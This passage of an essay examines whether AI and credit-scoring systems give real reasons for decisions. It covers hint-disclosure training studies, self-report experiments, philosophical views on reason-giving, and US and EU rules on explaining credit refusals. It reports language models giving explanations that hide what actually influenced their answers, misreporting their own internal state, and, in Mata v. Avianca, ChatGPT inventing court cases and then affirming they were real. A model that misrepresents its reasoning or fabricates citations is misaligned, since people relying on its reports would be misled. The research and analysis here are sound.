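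Researchers trained two models by rewarding explanations that mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. They measured success by the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on types of question that the models had not trained on. If half of the insertions changed the answer, a model would score about 0.66 by mentioning 83% of those that did and 17% of those that did not.

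In a simpler kind of training, Cheah and colleagues first taught models to answer yes or no when asked whether inserted words had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but their explanations still left out the influential words. Detecting an influence and disclosing it unprompted seem to be separate skills.

The training carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. One model that had learned to mention random words became somewhat better at mentioning a user's opinion, but the other model did not, and training on opinions didn't help with random words. The reward also depends only on whether the explanation mentions an influence, not on whether it correctly describes how the influence worked. A lender could use this method to make a model mention the branch manager's note, but only if someone had thought to train it on similar notes.

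A model's reports about its own state can be even less reliable than the reasons it gives for an answer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task, in which a program rejected every submission for a new reason. At each step, the models rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing internal buffers and resetting them to a neutral state, but that did nothing. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. In two models, the effect persisted even when they were instructed to ignore such language.

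Szeider points out that the ratings might accurately report some internal state that the wording had changed. Either way, the ratings did not track how the task was going. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. It sometimes did, but not dependably.

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into English instead of relying on the model's own account. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, do this with two copies of a model. One turns a pattern of activity into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt pattern match the original as closely as possible. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description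 can identify a pattern and still be wrong about what the pattern does.

Šekrst and Geld prefer a test that doesn't rely on the description. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced this component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step about Texas helped to produce the answer, though the test took considerable work for a single question.

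### Whether a language model can commit itself

Some philosophers would deny that a language model had given a reason even if a careful experiment showed that its stated consideration produced its answer. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds on Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments. Fenoglio argues that a language model's words never commit it to anything, because only the person in the exchange can judge whether what the model wrote is correct, and only people answer for the consequences.

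Greater ability would not change this, because undertaking a commitment means holding a position among others who can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word. Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could show that a system holds such a position, and presents this as a deliberate feature of the view. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

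In lending today, if a language model writes "your debts are too high" to an applicant, the lender has to defend the statement and treat the next applicant consistently. The model normally won't see what it wrote to the first applicant. In Rastogi's experiment, for example, every question came with no record of the earlier rejection.

It is less clear that the view identifies something missing from the model itself. Brandom's parrot makes no claim because it can't draw inferences from its words or withdraw them when challenged. A language model can do both. It still lacks a standing that other people grant, but they could grant it some of that standing. A lender might keep a record of the reasons a model gives and stop using the model if it departs from them. It is hard to say whether that would penalise the model or only inconvenience the lender. Not all of Brandom's followers agree with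 Fenoglio. Ryan Simonelli, who also holds that understanding consists in mastering inferences, has argued that AI systems could therefore understand concepts without having any feelings.

### Whether optimisation rules out responding to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot respond to norms because of how developers build them. To respond to a norm, a system must treat some boundaries as absolute and be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that these models can do neither, because their training combines honesty, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. A large enough gain in the others can outweigh any one of them, even if the penalty for lying is enormous.

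Sarma's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. In Sarma's view, the system was working normally when it produced the text its training favoured, and the lawyers were wrong to treat that text as testimony.

The argument has the same weakness as Lipton's argument about classifiers, which infers what a model contains from what its training rewards. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, objects that a training objective is not the same as the mechanism a model develops to meet it. After training, a model calculates its output from fixed weights, without using a score. Training with a single score could in principle produce a model that never breaks a certain rule, but whether it has done so must be determined for each model.

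Sarma also sets a requirement that fits prohibitions better than reasons in general. A loan officer who lets a wealthy guarantor outweigh a large debt is making a trade-off, which is an ordinary way of responding to reasons. If willingness to make trade-offs disqualified a decider, people would have no reasons for most of their lending decisions.

### The case that current models respond to reasons

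Sekatskaya thinks current language models arguably meet a modest standard that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent meets it if, in at least some possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. A model commenting on a friend's mediocre novel has to work out what honesty and kindness require in that case rather than apply a fixed rule.

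How much this proves depends on what "recognise" means. The loan formula would also give a different output if the applicant had no late payment, but nobody thinks it recognises a reason. Sekatskaya could reply that language models can respond to new reasons stated in ordinary words and explain how those reasons bear on the case. The loan formula can do neither, though a model's explanation would need the same checks as any other.

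Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, suggest a way to do such checks. They ask whether a system without feelings could act from principles of justice, as John Rawls required of citizens, not merely in accordance with them. Someone who keeps to fair terms only while it suits them is merely acting in accordance with the principles, whereas someone acting from them would keep to those terms even when they could gain by defecting. The difference is in how people would behave as circumstances change, so it doesn't depend on what they feel. Researchers can test a model on many more variations of a case than they could try on a person.

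Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's leading models are considerably skilled at moral reasoning, but do not think they have all the capacities that Rawls required. The hint experiments count somewhat against current models by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's own standard, because a model that argues for option C on its merits, but would have argued for option A without the hint, is not choosing C for its merits.

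Robust behaviour is not enough to show that a model acts for a reason either. A loan officer whose finger slips from nerves at every large debt behaves consistently, but the debt is not the officer's reason for the decision. A model would also have to stop relying on a consideration that turned out not to apply.

### Four tests on a language model's words

The table applies three of the tests for a reason to statements from this section. It leaves out the test of whether the model took the consideration to favour its output, because in every row the answer depends on which theory of motivating reasons is right.

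| What the model wrote | Favours the output | Produced the output | Model could defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Yes, conclusively | Makes no difference to the theorem | Yes, step by step |
| Correct steps in a problem it can't solve without writing them | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Usually |
| "I carried the one", said of 36 + 59 | Yes | No | Yes, as arithmetic |
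| A calculation fitted to the hint that the answer is 4 | No | No, the hint did | Only with more false steps |
| A complaint that a profile lacks a fact it contains | No | Unknown | No, the profile refutes it |

Language models differ most from earlier systems on the last of these tests. A language model can respond to an objection and change its answer, which a feature attribution can't do. But a fluent reply may be worthless, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* discovered, and on Fenoglio's view the people using the model would be the ones answering the challenge. A statement can also do well on this test and still fail the test of production, as the school method of addition does. Asking a model to defend its stated reasons is therefore a poor way to find out whether those reasons produced its answer.

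A lender could check both at once by adapting Rastogi's design. It would take applications that a language model had refused, citing a late payment, and add a letter explaining that the applicant was in hospital at the time. Copies of the same applications would get an irrelevant letter of the same length. If the hospital letter changed far more recommendations than the irrelevant one, and changed few where the model had not cited the late payment, the model would be giving up a consideration when it no longer applied. Neither the loan formula nor the nervous officer can do this. The result would satisfy most versions of the functional account of motivating reasons, but not Fenoglio, who would still want to know who was answerable for the refusal.

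## What people affected by a decision are owed

The refused applicant might want to know what caused the refusal, how to get a different decision, or whether the refusal was right. The late payment explains the refusal, because without it the lender would have approved the loan. But knowing this doesn't help the applicant get a different decision, because nobody can undo a late payment. Cutting the debt ratio from 30% to 16% would also have led to approval, and the applicant may be able to do that. Neither fact shows that the lender is right to give late payments so much weight.

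| What the lender provides | Cause of the refusal | A way to change it | A showing that it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full loan formula | Yes | Yes, with some arithmetic | No |
| A SHAP attribution | Partly, relative to a baseline | Not reliably | No |
| A counterfactual explanation | A difference that would have been enough | Yes, if the applicant can make the change | No |
| Reasons written by a language model | Only if tests show that they affected the output | Only if tests confirm it | Possibly, but a person has to judge |
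| The model's accuracy and error rates | No | No | Helps to justify using the model in general |
| A justification written by a person | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, if the reasons are good |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

When American lenders turn down an applicant, they must explain why. The duty is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, says in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender therefore can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

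A scoring model produces a number, so the lender has to derive the reasons from it. Lenders usually pick them from a standard list of short phrases called reason codes. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the duty, accepts two methods and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

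The average applicant from earlier has an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 20% and 0.5 late payments. Suppose people who only just got a loan had an average income of 45 thousand, a debt ratio of 32% and 0.2 late payments, for a score of 0.04.

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Gap from all applicants | Gap from people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
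| Debt ratio | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Late payments | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.64 |

If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, the debt ratio is the main reason for the refusal. If it compares the applicant with people who just passed, the main reason is the late payment, and the debt ratio isn't a reason at all. The lender could lawfully use either method. The gaps in the first comparison are the same as the applicant's SHAP attributions, so reason codes can mislead in the same way. The second method would leave out the debt ratio even though lowering it would have got the applicant the loan.

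The letter can also be brief. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. But they must name the real factor even if its relevance is unclear, as with "age of automobile".

When a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons given must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If an officer reviewed an applicant's debt but denied the loan out of dislike, a letter citing the debt would look compliant.

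The duty to give reasons has survived recent changes to the rules around it. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew its 2022 document on complex algorithms in May 2025. In April 2026 it amended Regulation B. The law firm Orrick lists three principal changes in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), and none of them concerns this duty.

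A change effective 21 July 2026 removed the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability, which can make a lender liable for a policy that disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. Applicants can still learn that length of residence counted against them, but they have lost one way to challenge its use.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the organisation relied on a contract or the person's consent to automate the decision, the person can also give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

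In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal.

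Although the phone company had made the refusal, the rules still covered the score. The CJEU had decided in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The company still had to give an explanation, however complex its system was.

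The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can give even when its model is a black box.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must show the protected information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule denying access when a trade secret is involved.

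The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. As adopted in 2024, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

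These rules mostly concern what caused a decision. The European ones also help people find out what to change, but none of them requires a lender to show that a refusal was right. The right to contest a decision comes closest, because someone at the lender then has to consider the applicant's objections.

### Whether everyone has a right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law provides. She bases it on a right to informed self-advocacy, according to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). People need to know an institution's rules so they can pursue their own goals within them, and how it applied those rules so they can challenge mistakes and unfairness. With an explanation, the refused applicant could pay down debt before applying again or dispute a late payment that never happened. On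 this view, a lender would owe applicants an explanation even if its decisions were just as good without one.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to a summary by MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

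Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a good case for explanations doesn't by itself establish a right to them, because a right has to be important enough to justify the burden it places on others. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant might ask why that matters. The bank may treat loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or use it only because it is correlated with wealth, which seems less fair. Taylor argues that answering this question takes a reason explanation, and automated systems may have no reasons to give. A right to explanation would also require companies to disclose far more about their decisions than anyone ever asked of bank managers.

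Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. This would reveal some injustices that no individual explanation could, because an applicant who knows exactly why they were refused still doesn't know how the lender treated everyone else. But the applicant can't learn how to get a loan from outcomes across a population, and Taylor admits it is unclear how well the approach protects individual autonomy.

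The mortgage example also gives a reason to ask the bank to defend its choices, since someone there chose to use loan history or to keep using a model that relied on it. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but points out that companies often keep those reasons secret. That seems to be a reason to require disclosure.

Another worry is that explanation tools don't do what reason-giving does in law. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, argue that officials who must give reasons tend to decide more carefully because they feel social pressure, which a model doesn't. The tools can still make people trust a system, which is risky if the explanation hasn't made the system more trustworthy. This objection is weaker when the duty to give reasons falls on the lender, whose staff respond to pressure and can change the model.

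### Why accuracy may not be enough

Buijsman argues that an accurate system can still produce worse decisions once people start working with it. He is replying to some philosophers who think an accurate system needs no explanation because better outcomes are what matter. In one of the experiments he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

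People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those assisted by an AI with 85% accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those assisted by one with 75% accuracy.

It is unclear whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. Buijsman acknowledges that feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little to help, but suspects this is because they don't produce real understanding. A few studies with explanations designed for the task had better results. In another study, people solved puzzles with help from a chatbot, and those who saw only its answers kept relying on it when it became less accurate. Seeing explanations seemed to make this less likely. This limited evidence supports testing each explanation in use more than it supports a general requirement to provide explanations.

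Buijsman also argues that to correct a mistaken decision, people need to know the reasoning behind it. Someone may accept all the facts in their file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them. Publishing a model's purpose, accuracy and biases would help people object to the model as a whole, but not to its decision about them.

Buijsman does not conclude that nobody should use opaque AI for important decisions. He wants to keep its output separate from the final decision, so that a person can explain the decision without mentioning the AI. He gives three examples:

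- A system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
- In a breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI examined each scan independently. A concern from either led to further tests.
- A health insurer automatically pays claims that score highly. Its staff assess the rest without any help from the AI, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

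A lender could copy the insurer by approving high scorers automatically and sending everyone else to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. The officer could consider that the refused applicant had been in hospital. But the officer would also know that every file had failed the automatic check, which might influence the decision. The officer could also be less accurate than the model, or refuse people out of dislike and cite their debts. The arrangement therefore guarantees that someone can give reasons for each refusal, but not that those reasons are the real ones. And if the model wrongly sent more people from one group for review, approved applicants would have no cause to complain and the others might never learn why they faced extra scrutiny.

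### The case for justification instead

Babic and colleagues think the demand for explanations is aimed at the wrong target. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An effective explanation of a decision gives the decider's motivating reasons.
2. LIME and SHAP promise such reasons for a black box but only rationalise its output.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which show that a decision is acceptable whatever led to it.
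4. People can supply normative reasons by moral argument, without knowing how the model works.
5. So people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

They still favour simple models where these work, but doubt that such models can replace large ones that handle images or text.

On one view, trust doesn't require understanding. Scientists don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Understanding isn't enough for trust either, on this view. An algorithm for allocating organs could be simple and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People would trust it less once they understood it.

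Their comparison with law starts with American appeals courts. An appeals judge usually accepts the facts found at trial and checks the trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors. For example, the appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but this normally makes no difference, because the appeal is about whether the stated reasons support the decision.

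Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. He couldn't tell from a list of feature attributions whether his place was fair. A justification would be based on how he compares with other patients in how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he could expect to live afterwards. It might also include a rule that race must never count.

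In an extreme version of the case, the hospital's queue for organs has 100 patients. The first 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The last 50, including Tom at 57th, are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. They consider the defence that the hospital ordered the queue by chance, but think chance is usually the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open how much a justification should depend on the procedure and how much on the outcome.

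Babic and colleagues don't think every automated output needs a justification. It would make no sense to demand one for each trade by a financial algorithm, but patients competing for scarce organs may have a right to one. In cases between these extremes, people could get one by applying for it. Requiring justifications would check power, make institutions stop and think, and show respect for people who lose out. Babic and colleagues want humans to do the moral reasoning and take the blame if a decision is unjustified.

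The argument is right that Tom needs more than an attribution, but some justifications, such as "race played no part" or "we drew lots", are claims about what caused the decision. If the hospital had drawn lots, the chance of all 50 white patients coming first would have been about 1 in 10²⁹, so Tom would have good reason to doubt that it did. He could not judge the justification without evidence about how the algorithm had ranked him.

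The comparison with an appeals court has the same limitation. The court can review a trial judge's reasons because the judge has stated them, whereas a black box gives the reviewer only an output. Babic and colleagues also accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so the real cause of a decision is sometimes relevant even there.

### Right on average and wrong about one person

A lender could justify the loan model in general by showing that it predicts well, uses relevant features and applies the same rule to everyone. Whether this justifies refusing the applicant depends on how the model might be wrong about them.

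The applicant may be among the third of similar people who would have repaid. In that case, the lender made no mistake that anyone could have found at the time. The lender can only show that it assessed the risk fairly and that the risk was too high. The argument for trusting a justified model is strongest in this case, although some philosophers deny that statistics about other people can justify such a refusal.

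Justifying the rule on late payments doesn't determine whether to make an exception for an applicant who paid late because they were in hospital. A review that accepted the existing findings of fact, as appeals courts usually do, would not help that applicant.

The hardest case for Babic and colleagues is when the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant's true score is 0.1, so the lender's own rule would have given them the loan. The refusal is therefore unjustified, even if everything the lender says in defence of its model is true. Reliability figures won't reveal the error, because if one file in a thousand contains a mistake like this, correcting them all would change the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

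The applicant can correct the record only if they know what is in it, and they are much more likely to check it if the lender tells them that the late payment made the difference. That explanation is causal, so it doesn't require the model to have motivating reasons. Babic and colleagues are right that LIME and SHAP can't supply motivating reasons, but they overlook causal explanations like this one because they treat an effective explanation as one that gives motivating reasons.
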